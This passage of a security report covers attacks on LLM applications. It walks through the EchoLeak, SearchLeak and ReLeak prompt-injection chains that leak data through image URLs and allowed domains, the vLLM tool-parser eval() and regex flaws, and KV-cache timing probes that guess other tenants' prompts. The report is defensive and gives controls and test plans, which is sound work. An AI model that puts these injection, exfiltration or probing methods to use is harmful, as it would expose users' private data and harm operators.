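Measuring a filter's false-alarm rate requires a large sample of the application's real, benign traffic, because public test sets contain a different mix of subjects. If a filter flags none of 600 benign requests, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.5%, the rate that produced the 5,000 false alerts above. Confirming a rate below 0.009% would take more than 33,000 benign requests with no false alarms.

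### Boundary or alarm

People disagree about whether filters belong in a security design. A security boundary, such as a check on whether an employee may cancel an order, should hold however an attacker phrases the request. A classifier makes some errors, and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through in 22 attempts. Schwarz considers filters useful but notes that they can fail when an attack relies on the structure or history of a conversation rather than particular words. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the classifier meant to detect injected instructions failed to stop a malicious email.

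Defenders of filters can reply that those 22 attempts would also produce about 20 alerts. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, a benign account would produce an average of 0.11 alerts over 22 requests. Counting alerts per account is therefore far more informative than examining each alert separately, and it may let the operator suspend the account before an attempt succeeds. The attacker then has to spend time and money on new accounts.

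This reply is convincing for API clients, with some exceptions. False alarms cluster around certain customers, such as a security company that writes about malware all day and triggers the filter repeatedly. In one test, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 37.3% of benign replies about cybercrime. An attacker can also practise on a private copy of an openly released guard without producing any alerts. The freight supplier has no account to suspend and normally cannot see whether its text passed, so it gets less feedback from each attempt but also leaves fewer traces.

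A filter is worth having because it hinders attacks and raises alerts, provided that someone reads them, but passing the filter should never authorise an action. Oblakov and colleagues similarly treat a guard's verdict as one input to a moderation policy. An assessor can check whether a system relies on the filter for authorisation by switching it off in the test environment and repeating the attacks. If an injected instruction can then cancel another customer's order, the permission check is at fault, even if the filter stopped every earlier attempt.

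## What happens when software trusts the model's output?

The freight supplier's page can influence what the model writes, so the model's answer deserves no more trust than the page. Many applications still treat the answer as trusted text. The retailer's assistant might display it in a browser, turn part of it into a tool call, insert a name from it into a database query, or pass a file name from it to a command-line program. Each program that receives this text gives certain characters a special meaning, and a string that is harmless in one can act as a command in another.

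### One name, six destinations

A supplier's name in the model's answer, such as "O'Neill & Sons <Cork>", can break several programs even though nobody chose it to cause trouble.

| Destination | What can go wrong | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser takes "<Cork>" for an unknown HTML tag and doesn't display it | Encode special characters, for example "<" as "&amp;lt;" |
| Database query | The apostrophe ends the text value, and the rest of the name becomes part of the command | Send the value separately from the query, as a parameter |
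| Shell command | The shell treats the apostrophe as a quotation mark and "&" as the end of a command | Start the program directly with a list of arguments, without a shell |
| Web address | "&" separates parameters, so the receiving site gets only "O'Neill" | Encode "&" as "%26" |
| Page template | Nothing with this name, but the template engine would run an expression in its own syntax | Pass the text to a fixed template as a value |
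| Spreadsheet | Nothing with this name, but a cell that begins with "=" becomes a formula | Store the value as text |

No single encoding suits every destination for the model's output. HTML encoding turns `&` into `&amp;`, which adds a semicolon, and a semicolon ends a command in a shell. If a name containing `&` were HTML-encoded before being stored in a database, later searches for the original name would fail. The application should keep the original text and encode it for each destination just before sending it there.

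Encoding keeps data from being interpreted as commands, but the data itself can still be harmful. For example, a correctly encoded web address can point to an attacker's server.

### How an image can send data out

Most chat windows accept answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, and convert them to HTML. The browser requests a link's address only if the user clicks it, but it requests an image's address automatically when it displays the answer. That address can contain text, which the server receiving the request usually logs. If injected instructions make the model write an image address that includes a line from a private email, displaying the answer sends that line to the server's owner, and the user sees at most a broken image.

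Willison (2025) remarked that such attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. They work only on a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and the ability to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the attack, and the ability to send data out is often the easiest to remove.

### EchoLeak as a chain of failures

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security found a way to extract data from it with one email from outside the organisation. The employee didn't have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal material. The email's instructions made the model take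 the most sensitive information from its context and put it in an image address, and the browser then requested the image.

Five components had to fail for this to work. The controls in the table are general ones, not a description of Microsoft's repair.

| Component | Assumption that failed | Control that would have held |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the employee's data | Outside email can safely share a prompt with internal files | Use internal sources only, unless the employee asks about an outside message, and then use that message alone |
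| Injection classifier | The classifier will catch a malicious email | A limit that doesn't depend on wording, such as no external addresses in an answer that draws on outside text |
| Link redaction | The redaction code recognises every link that the chat window will display | Convert the answer to HTML first, then remove every address that the application did not supply |
| Automatic image loading | Displaying an answer sends nothing out | Do not load images from a model's answer |
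| Content security policy | A request to an allowed domain goes no further | Allow only hosts that serve fixed files and cannot fetch other addresses |

Copilot was meant to remove external links before the user saw them, but some got through because its redaction code recognised fewer forms of Markdown link than the chat window did. Checking the finished HTML avoids this because the check and the browser then work from the same structure. Each link's full address should exactly match an approved one, since the model could otherwise append data to an approved address.

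A website sends the browser a content security policy, which lists the places from which a page may load images and other content. Copilot's policy blocked the attacker's server, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetched whatever address a request gave it, so the browser contacted Teams and Teams contacted the attacker. The policy also allowed every site under sharepoint.com, where any Microsoft customer can have a site. Aim's researchers found a route through SharePoint too, but it required the employee to accept an invitation.

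Blocking images or tightening the policy would have stopped the automatic leak, but data could still have leaked when a user clicked a link. Keeping outside email separate from internal files would have prevented both kinds of leak. However, the model then couldn't tell an employee whether a supplier's latest email matches the signed contract, because that requires using both together.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) propose similar controls and a matrix showing which control stops which step. The matrix is theoretical, since they ran no experiments, and parts of it are debatable. For example, it lists a check on the model's output as unable to stop automatic image loading, although their description of that check includes dropping disallowed images.

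Ravia calls the central problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to use data that the text's author has no right to see. Ravia compares this to a program that runs with high privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them, argues that existing public guardrails do not address it, and recommends Aim's own product. The concept helps explain why the email was dangerous, but three of the five controls above are ordinary web engineering.

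The email could also contain an instruction telling Copilot not to cite it, which would hide the source of the odd answer. An application can prevent this by listing the retrieved documents itself instead of relying on the model to name them.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May. The public record, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly because it did not count effects beyond Copilot (GCVE, 2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. To Ravia's knowledge, no setting available to customers' administrators would have prevented the attack.

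### The same way out in 2026

A year later, researchers at the data security company Varonis got data out of Copilot through another allowed domain. Their attack on Copilot's enterprise search, described in *SearchLeak* (2026), began when an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. The search page ran text from the link's address as a prompt. Separating outside email from internal files would not have helped, because the attacker's text arrived as the employee's own question. The employee would have had a chance to notice the text if the page had put it in the search box and waited for them to press Enter.

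Copilot had a safeguard that made the browser show HTML in its answers as plain text, but it took effect only when the answer was complete. While the answer was still streaming, the browser displayed an image in the answer by requesting it from a Bing address, which the content security policy allowed. Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the subject line of an email. In Varonis' demonstration, the subject line included a security code.

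The policy that Ravia had published in 2025 already allowed bing.com. When Microsoft closed the route through Teams, it evidently left at least one allowed domain that could forward a request. Varonis advises operators to look for such domains and to clean the answer as the browser renders it, not afterwards.

The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. Microsoft had fixed it by the time Varonis published its account on 15 June. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation.

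In December 2026, the former Aim researchers, now at Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks, named ReLeak, that required no click. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes one that again used Bing, along with a Markdown image, and two that did not depend on the chat window. In one of these two, Copilot wrote confidential data into a web address inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, and Microsoft's background software fetched the address. In the other, code that Copilot ran in a supposedly isolated environment contacted an outside server. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the researchers reported the attacks to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, after the SearchLeak repair, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

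These cases come from companies that sell security products, and they show what was possible, not how often attackers succeed. Still, the repeated use of allowed Microsoft services is a strong reason to control outgoing requests on servers as well as in the browser, because a browser's policy doesn't affect requests that Bing or a document service makes.

### Finding a tool call in generated text

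Models usually write a tool call between an opening and a closing marker. A parser searches the generated text for these markers and decodes the text between them. The format varies by model (some calls resemble Python code or XML), so inference engines such as vLLM have a separate parser for each format.

A parser that works on text can't distinguish a tool call from a quotation of one. Suppose a developer at the retailer asks the assistant to explain a log file that contains an old call to cancel an order. The model quotes the call with its markers, and the parser treats the quotation as a new request to cancel. An attacker could plant such a quotation in a document and ask for a word-for-word copy. The tokenizer can create a similar problem on the input side by producing forged tool-result markers.

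The parser can avoid some of these mistakes by checking token ids instead of characters, because an imitation spelled with ordinary tokens doesn't count as a marker. But if the tokenizer has already converted the quoted marker in the input into its reserved id, the model may copy that id into its answer, and the parser will accept it. The model can also produce a real marker by mistake. The application therefore has to check every call as if an outsider had written it.

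### A parser that executed its input

In August 2025, vLLM's developers published an advisory warning that the tool-call parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, could run code on the server. The parser receives tool arguments as text and converts each one to the type given in the tool's description, so "30" becomes a number if the description specifies one. When the description gave no type, or one that the parser did not recognise, the parser passed the text to Python's eval() function, which turns a written list into a real list but also runs any program code in the text.

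OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists three conditions for reaching that code: the operator had to enable tool calling, the operator had to select this parser, and an argument had to have a missing or unknown type. An API client usually sends the tool descriptions with the request, so it could probably meet the third condition itself. It then had to get the model to write malicious code as the value of that argument. The advisory covers only authenticated users, but a document's author might be able to do the same through prompt injection if the application already offered a tool with an untyped argument.

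The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* reports that the parser was added to vLLM in July 2025 and that the flaw was disclosed and patched on 20 August. It affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it important but not critical because an attacker needs valid credentials, though that requirement offers less protection for a service where anyone can buy an account.

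The safe way to convert arguments is to use a function that accepts only plain values, such as numbers, strings and lists. Validating the arguments after conversion would have been too late here, because eval() had already run the code.

A parser can also fail by taking too long. vLLM's parser for Python-style calls used a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to find them. The pattern contained nested repetitions, so on some inputs the parser tried a huge number of ways to divide the text before giving up. An attacker could use this to slow the service severely or make it unavailable. Intruder lists versions from 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.9.0 as affected and gives a severity score of 6.5. Corgea's *CVE-2025-48887* adds that a stuck request also keeps its intermediate results in the graphics processor's memory, which leaves less for other users.

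The fix reduced the growth in matching time from 2^N to N², where N is the length of the input. At N = 30, this cuts about a billion steps to 900. But the developers warned that the new pattern "may still be problematic", because an input of length 10,000 would still take about 100 million steps. Limiting the length of tool calls and the parser's running time would contain the problem in both versions.

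### What a schema can guarantee

Many services can constrain the model's output to a schema, like the ones that define a tool's arguments. At each step, the inference engine removes every token that would break the schema and picks from the rest. Suppose the retailer's schema for order changes allows the actions "refund" and "cancel", a five-digit order number, an amount from 0 to 500 and a reason in free text. The following output satisfies it.

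```json
{
  "action": "refund",
  "order_id": "48213",
  "amount": 480.00,
  "reason": "Delivered 9 days late"
}
```

The schema guarantees that another program can read this object and find the fields it expects, but not that the delivery was late. Order 48213 may belong to another customer, or the employee may be allowed to refund only 100. The reason is a string, so it could contain a Markdown image or a spreadsheet formula. The application has to look up the delivery date, check the employee's permissions and encode the reason wherever it displays or stores it.

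A stricter schema could list only the employee's own order numbers, so that the model could not name any others. The order system should still check ownership, because an order's owner can change and other software may call the system without using the schema. The schema also doesn't protect a call that a gateway rewrites afterwards.

Schemas can also introduce errors. If the order number is required and the conversation doesn't contain one, the model has to write five digits anyway. Allowing an empty value lets the model indicate that the number is missing. Output that reaches the length limit can break off mid-object, so the application must check why generation stopped. A schema supplied by a client can also crash some servers.

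Reddy and Gujral include schemas among their recommended output checks but note that schema validation cannot reliably prevent prompt injection. An injected instruction can produce a refund that matches the schema.

### Testing each destination

An assessor can test output handling by replacing the model, in a test environment, with a small program that returns a fixed answer containing a canary. This tests the browser, parser or database code alone, without waiting for the model to produce unsafe output, and the result doesn't vary between runs.

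| Destination | Inert canary | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Web page that should show HTML as text | A word between HTML tags for bold type | The word appears in bold |
| Image display | An image address on the assessor's own server, with a random label and no data | The server receives a request |
| Database | A name with an apostrophe | An error, or a stored name that differs from the original |
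| Shell command | A name with a space and an ampersand | The program receives anything but one argument with the exact name |
| Page template | A sum in the template's own syntax | The result appears instead of the sum |
| Spreadsheet | A sum that begins with an equals sign | The cell shows the total |
| Tool-call parser | A quoted call to a test tool that only writes to a log | A log entry appears |

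The assessor should run each test with and without streaming. In the streamed tests, the replacement program should split the canary at different points and pause before it finishes the answer. A test of only the completed page would have missed SearchLeak.

A second set of tests uses the real model and places the canary instruction in a document that arrives through the normal upload or email route. These tests measure how often an outsider could trigger a failure. OWASP advises reporting reproduction rates for such tests instead of a single pass or fail. It also finds that checking the downstream system for an effect usually works better than scanning the model's answer. For a refund, the tester would check the test ledger.

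To test the tool layer, the assessor writes tool calls by hand and sends them directly to the program that checks permissions, using an ordinary employee's credentials. The assessor first sends a valid call for a test order that the employee is allowed to change, to confirm that the tool works. The assessor then changes one thing at a time: another customer's order, an amount above the employee's limit, an unknown field, a missing field, or a number written as text. Unless the documentation permits the altered call, it should fail and leave the order unchanged.

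Outbound monitoring covers routes the assessor did not think to test. Every canary address needs its own random label on a domain the assessor controls, so that a request identifies the test that caused it. The assessor should record both domain-name lookups and web requests, since a firewall may block a request after the lookup has already revealed the label. Monitoring the employee's browser isn't enough, because in EchoLeak and SearchLeak the browser contacted only an allowed Microsoft domain, and a server made the request to the attacker. Monitoring should also continue after the chat ends, because in ReLeak the background software could later fetch an address from a generated file.

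The assessor should review the list of allowed domains separately, checking whether anyone outside the organisation can publish content on each domain and whether any service there fetches an address supplied in a request. If another company runs the domain, the assessor may find the answers in that company's documentation, but needs its permission to run active tests.

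## Can one customer's requests affect or expose another's?

Customers of a hosted model share its processors and often its stored calculations. Researchers have shown that an attacker who is also a customer can exploit this sharing by sending ordinary, valid requests. The attacker can learn whether another customer recently sent a particular text, change the answer another customer receives, or stop that answer from arriving.

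### What requests have in common

When an inference engine batches requests from many customers, the requests share one scheduler and one pool of memory, called the KV cache. The cache holds intermediate results known as keys and values.

vLLM divides this cache into blocks, by default of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a hash computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, and a new request reuses stored blocks for as long as the labels match. As Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, points out, the label says nothing about who sent the text, so a request can match a stranger's prompt as easily as the same customer's earlier one. SGLang keeps prefixes in a tree, which can match them in finer steps.

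When the engine reuses cached blocks, it has less of the prompt to process before the first token. On an A100, a data-centre processor, Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token when the engine had to compute a 2,119-token opening and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache. The difference is 116.8 milliseconds, or about 0.9 milliseconds per block if spread evenly. A customer who knows how long an uncached prompt takes can tell from a fast answer that someone has recently sent the same opening.

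### What a fast answer gives away

How much an attacker learns depends on what they already know. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, discovering 16 unknown tokens at once would mean searching about 10^83 combinations, but checking a guess is far easier. A competitor that knows the retailer's standing instructions and the wording of its standard contract query can fill in a freight supplier's name, send the prompt from its own account and see whether the answer comes quickly. Addagada notes that this check takes one request per name and that larger blocks don't prevent it.

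This difference explains why published success rates vary so much. According to Addagada, the EarlyBird attack recovered whole prompts in every trial when the cache matched single tokens, a setting that vLLM has since removed. The InputSnatch attack filled in blanks in known medical templates. Under realistic limits on time and request rate, it extracted 62% of diseases but only 13.5% of symptom descriptions.

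The attacker's probe also enters the cache, so sending it again produces a fast answer whether or not the victim ever sent that text. The attacker therefore gets only one clean measurement per guess until the entry expires. If a correct guess matches only one extra block, the 0.9 milliseconds it saves will usually be too small to distinguish from network noise.

Longer matches with cached text are easier to detect. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) reports that cached and uncached prefixes were perfectly distinguishable over a real wide-area network with an average round trip of 78.4 milliseconds. The server ran llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers. Slower hardware probably helped, because it takes longer to process an uncached prompt.

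### The first large audit

Gu and colleagues (2025) reported the first large audit of commercial services in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They compared the delays for prompts that should already have been in the cache from an earlier request with the delays for fresh prompts that could not be, and tested the null hypothesis that both sets of delays come from the same distribution. If the test rejects this hypothesis when one account sends the earlier request and another measures the delays, the two accounts probably share a cache.

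Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers and detected caching at eight. Seven of those eight, including OpenAI, shared cached data across all users. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results. By 2026 most providers kept a separate cache for each account or organisation.

The audit found a leak, but its attempts to extract prompts failed. Later work sometimes overstates this result by describing it as token-by-token reconstruction of prompts on commercial services. A provider that shares its cache between customers still lets one customer check guesses about another's prompts, which is serious when the guess is, for example, a patient's name.

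### How a gateway can undo the separation

Separate caches protect customers only if the provider can tell the customers apart. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, normally forwards its customers' requests with its own provider credentials, so they appear to the provider as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether OpenRouter's customers therefore share a cache.

Fahey compared three routes: direct access to the provider, OpenRouter with its pooled credentials, and OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key. On each route, the simulated victim and attacker used either the same account or two different ones, making six arrangements. Fahey tested all six on one model each from Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI between 12 November and 8 December 2025, with 250 sample pairs per arrangement.

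For each pair, the software first sent a random prompt to measure a cache miss. The victim then sent a different random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and the attacker sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens. Because the two measurements alternated, changes in server load affected both about equally.

Fahey used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the delays. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two samples in the share of requests finished by any given time. With n pairs, the p-value is roughly 2 × exp(−nD²). Fahey followed Gu and colleagues in requiring p below 10^-8. With 250 pairs, D must be above about 0.28 to meet that threshold.

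The second signal was the usage field `cached_tokens`, where some providers report how much of a prompt came from the cache. Fahey counted this as evidence of caching if the field showed at least 90% of the shared prefix as cached in more than half the probes. The table shows which signal indicated caching.

| Route and accounts | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, same account | Timing and usage field | Timing | Usage field |
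| Direct, two accounts | Neither (p = 0.0083) | Neither (p = 0.61) | Neither (p = 0.69) |
| Pooled credentials, same account | Usage field | Timing | Usage field |
| Pooled credentials, two accounts | Usage field | Timing (p = 4.1 × 10^-15) | Usage field, in 4.8% of probes |
| Own key, same account | Usage field | Timing and usage field | Usage field |
| Own keys, two accounts | Neither (p = 0.69) | Neither (p = 0.61) | Neither (p = 0.16) |

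The pattern fits Fahey's explanation. Two accounts had separate caches when they accessed the provider directly, shared a cache when they used OpenRouter's credentials, and had separate caches again when each used its own key. The evidence is strong for Fireworks and for Groq, where every cross-account probe that reported a count exceeded the 90% mark.

The evidence is weaker for OpenAI. Its hit rate of 4.8% is far below Fahey's 50% criterion, although the paper counts OpenAI among the providers with sharing. Fahey argues that any hit matters when the prompts are random. This is reasonable because two random prefixes of that length would not match by chance, so the result supports occasional sharing. The timing test used too few pairs to confirm it. Hits in 4.8% of probes can produce a D of at most 0.048, and reaching the threshold with a D that small would have taken about 8,300 pairs.

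The same-account tests also show that timing can be unreliable. Caching was working in all nine, but the timing difference reached the threshold in only four. In one of those four, Groq's direct test, cache hits were slower than misses (0.766 seconds against 0.460). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects any difference between distributions, including one in the wrong direction, so that result isn't evidence that caching sped up responses. The usage field confirmed caching for Groq and OpenAI in every same-account test, so the absence of reported cache hits in the direct cross-account tests is more convincing evidence that the accounts didn't share a cache.

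The Groq test is worth running again. Fahey's text gives p-values of 0.13 to 0.69 for direct access across accounts, but the paper's table lists 0.0083 for Groq, where probes were faster after the victim's request. If the caches were fully separate, six tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 5% of the time. The usage field showed no sharing, so chance is a plausible explanation.

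Fahey contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but did not reply to the invitation. It does not appear to have responded publicly since. As of June 2026, OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* explains how the gateway sends related requests to the same provider and reports cached_tokens to customers, but does not discuss separation between customers. According to OpenRouter's *response caching*, a separate feature stores finished answers, with each cache limited to a single API key. That limit doesn't apply to the providers' prefix caches.

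### Many users behind one key

This problem can also occur without a gateway. If the retailer's public chatbot sends every shopper's question with one API key, the provider sees one organisation and may keep one cache for all of them. OpenAI states that it does not share caches across organisations, but that does not protect the shoppers from each other. A shopper can look for cache hits by timing the answers, and can also read the usage field if the application passes it on.

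OpenAI lets an application attach a prompt_cache_key to each request. When Fahey wrote, the key mainly influenced which server received the request, so two customers could still share a cache. By November 2026, OpenAI's documentation recommended separate keys to "help prevent cache-hit probing across users". A gateway could send a different key for each of its customers.

To check this, an assessor should measure response times as well as read the usage field. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* warns that after a key changes, the service can report a cache miss "without a physical cache miss". The field could then show zero while the server still reuses the stored results and answers sooner.

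Giving each customer a separate cache key can cost more than not caching at all. For GPT-5.6 and later models, writing a prefix to the cache normally costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it costs 0.1 times on most of them. If ten shoppers each ask one question and share a cached copy of the retailer's instructions, those instructions cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the price of processing them once without caching. With a separate key for each shopper, all ten requests write to the cache, and the total rises to 12.5 times that price, compared with 10 times if caching is off.

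### Wrong answers caused by someone else's request

Caches and schedulers can also fail outright, and a combination of individually harmless requests may trigger the failure. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a fuzzer called GRIEF to look for such combinations. A fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs and checks for failures. GRIEF's inputs are timed traces, which specify when several clients send, cancel or abandon their requests. It alters them by shifting events in time, adding or removing events, and splicing traces together. It prioritises traces that fill the cache and then put the server under pressure.

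GRIEF's test oracles check for three kinds of evidence. The first is visible misbehaviour, such as a crash, a stall or a corrupted answer. The second is a suspicious cache event, such as a block reused under the wrong conditions. The third is a difference between answers to the same prompt when it runs alongside different requests. GRIEF can make this comparison because it can hold a prompt's text constant while changing everything around it.

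Different answers do not prove a fault. Batching can change the order of additions inside the model, and the resulting rounding differences may tip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious trace with random sampling switched off and finds the first token that differs from the original answer. Using the log-probabilities from the replay, it calculates

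Δ = L(replayed token) − L(original token).

GRIEF treats the difference as noise if the original token is among the N most likely and Δ is below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, if the replay gives "87" a probability of 0.48 and the original token "63" a probability of 0.46, Δ is about 0.04 and GRIEF dismisses the case. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.0001, Δ is about 9.2 and GRIEF reports a fault. The rule will miss a fault that only changes which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

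GRIEF ran on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. The paper's text reports 15 vulnerabilities, but its summary table lists 13: seven cases of corrupted or poorly isolated state, four slowdowns and two crashes. Both the text and the table report that the engines' developers confirmed 10.

One confirmed fault, CVE-2026-7141, let a request reuse stale cache contents. Zhao and colleagues measured its effect by running school arithmetic problems alone, beside a normal request, and beside one that triggered the fault. In one problem, the model had to add 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. It answered 87 in all ten solo trials, but left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials with the trigger. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error. In the retailer's assistant, the same kind of fault might drop one item from a penalty calculation.

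The fault doesn't appear to let an attacker choose which wrong answer the victim gets. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. This suggests damaged state, with no sign that the victim received the attacker's words, although one passage of the paper describes a wrong value as copied from another request. The trials used schedules already known to trigger the fault, so they don't indicate how often it would occur in ordinary traffic.

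Other faults do disclose text. Ibrahim and colleagues found that llama.cpp let one authenticated client restore a conversation that another tenant had saved on the same server, and the attack worked in all 200 trials. It exploits a missing permission check and does not rely on timing.

### One client that stalls a server

A single client that never had more than one request in progress caused the most severe slowdown in the GRIEF study. In the baseline period, eight other clients on the same vLLM server completed 3,618 requests with a median time to first token of 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median of 18.8 seconds. Once the interference stopped, the median returned to 12.2 milliseconds.

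Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold increase in delay, though the medians they print work out to about 1,550-fold. Both figures leave out most of the harm, because nearly all the victims' requests got no answer and so had no delay to measure.

The attacker's request added work for the server's main processor at every step, and the operating system kept pausing the one loop that drives the engine for everybody. The graphics processor sat idle between steps, whereas an ordinary queue behind a large job would have kept it busy. Fair scheduling inside the engine can't help while the loop is paused, and a limit on simultaneous requests would not have stopped a client that used only one. The operator has to restrict the request options that create the extra work, or give tenants separate engine processes. The server stayed up and returned no errors, so a basic health check would have passed.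 Operators should therefore monitor each tenant's time to first token.

GRIEF also crashed an SGLang server that was offering LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customize a model for one customer. A burst of valid requests for the base model and two adapters made the scheduler lose track of which adapters were loaded, and the process ended. Replaying the requests crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

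### What each fix costs

The most reliable protection against prefix timing attacks is to stop tenants from sharing cache entries. An engine can keep a separate cache for each tenant, or add a secret value called a salt to the first block's hash. Every later hash depends on the first, so the same text gets different hashes for tenants with different salts. vLLM supports this through cache_salt. Each tenant still reuses its own prefixes, but the engine must compute and store common text separately for each tenant.

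Three studies propose arrangements with less overhead. Addagada (2026) suggests adding the salt only where prompts begin to differ. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) isolates cache entries only when the difference in response time between hits and misses is large enough to exploit. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) leaves the cache shared and delays answers so that a hit looks like a miss.

| Fix | Reported performance | What remains exposed |
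|---|---|---|
| Separate caches, or a salt at the start | Median time to first token about 45% higher on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load, per Yan and Zhang | Users who share one cache or salt |
| Salt where prompts differ | An estimated 92.8% of the benefit kept when 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are common, or 62.6% when 1,500 are, per Addagada | Private text placed before the salt |
| Isolation only when exploitable | Up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than full isolation, per *CacheSolidarity* | Leaks that the system wrongly judges too small to exploit |
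| Delayed answers | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of isolation, per Yan and Zhang | The first few probes |
| Scheduling limits | No comparable figure | All cache timing, since the limits address slowdowns |

Each study uses isolation as the baseline its own method is meant to beat, so the figures may come from workloads where isolation performs badly. The extra computation depends on how much text tenants have in common. If no other company uses the retailer's 2,000 tokens of instructions, a salt per company adds almost no computation, but a salt per shopper would mean computing the same instructions thousands of times. Yan and Zhang found that isolation slowed smaller models several-fold as load rose.

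Addagada extrapolated the 92.8% from the two timings on the A100. The defence ran only in simulation, and vLLM's current option can only place the salt at the start. Someone also has to decide where private text begins, and a mistake exposes that text.

Yan and Zhang reason that an attacker must try many continuations to reconstruct a secret, so their system counts the new continuations that appear under a sensitive prefix across all accounts. Once the count passes a limit, the system delays every piece of the answer by the same amount, while the processor moves on to other work. But Addagada's check needs only one request, so it would finish before the count reached the limit, and Yan and Zhang acknowledge that their system doesn't hide the earliest probes. An attacker could also exceed the limit on purpose to make the prefix's legitimate users wait. The delay is useless if the response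 reports cached_tokens.

For confidential prompts, separate caches or a salt at the start of the prompt are therefore the better choice, even though they reduce cache reuse. Each cache or salt should be shared only among people who may see each other's data. A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns them for similar questions. A salt does not protect this kind of cache because it does not make two questions less similar. The operator can instead give each tenant a separate search index, and Yan and Zhang report that delaying answers also works.

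### Testing with the assessor's own accounts

An assessor can test for shared caches with two accounts, without guessing at anyone's prompts. One account acts as the victim and sends random text, and the other probes for that text. A random prefix can't match a real customer's prompt, so a hit reveals only the assessor's own data.

Every route needs the same three measurements. The first uses one account for both roles, to confirm that caching works and the test can detect it. The second uses both accounts. The third sends a prefix that neither account has used, to catch fixed text the service adds to every prompt. For a gateway, the assessor should repeat all three with direct access, pooled credentials and the customer's own keys. At 250 pairs of 4,096-token prompts, with three requests per pair, each arrangement uses about 3.1 million input tokens.

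The prompt's structure also affects whether a probe gets a cache hit. GPT-5.6 and later models match prefixes only at certain boundaries, normally the ends of messages, and only if the prefix has at least 1,024 tokens. Fahey's design, in which the probe differs in the last 5% of the text, could therefore fail to get a hit on these models, even within one account, if all the text is in a single message. The victim should send the shared text as a complete message, and the probe should repeat that message and add another.

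A cross-account cache hit in the usage field on random text is a finding, and the report should give the hit rate. For timing tests, the assessor should set the threshold and sample size in advance and require hits to be faster than misses. If the same-account test shows no timing difference, timing can't show that the accounts are separate, so the result is inconclusive unless the usage field settles it.

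Tests for corruption, stalls and crashes could harm real customers, so assessors should run them on a server that they control or that the provider has set aside, using only their own test tenants.

| Failure | Set-up | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers | Problems with known answers, run alone, beside a normal request and beside heavy mixed traffic, with random sampling off | An answer changes in repeated runs, and the log-probabilities rule out a near-tie |
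| Slowdown | Steady requests from one tenant while another tries each permitted option at its highest value | The first tenant's time to first token exceeds an agreed limit |
| Crash | A timed mix of valid requests, cancellations and adapters | The process ends or stops answering |
| Access to saved state | A random canary in one tenant's saved conversation, then an attempt to restore it with another tenant's credentials | The canary comes back |

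The assessor should record the exact timing of every request, because a crash can come well after the requests that caused it. In the SGLang case, the server's log showed mostly successful responses until the crash.

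## What do probabilities, usage data and packet sizes reveal?

Producing an answer creates by-products that can reveal confidential information, even when every component works as designed. The paying client receives every field in the API's response, including token counts and sometimes probabilities. A network eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, cannot decrypt the traffic but can measure the size and timing of each packet. A log reader, such as a support contractor with access to the retailer's monitoring system, sees whatever the software stores.

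### Why probabilities reveal a model's width

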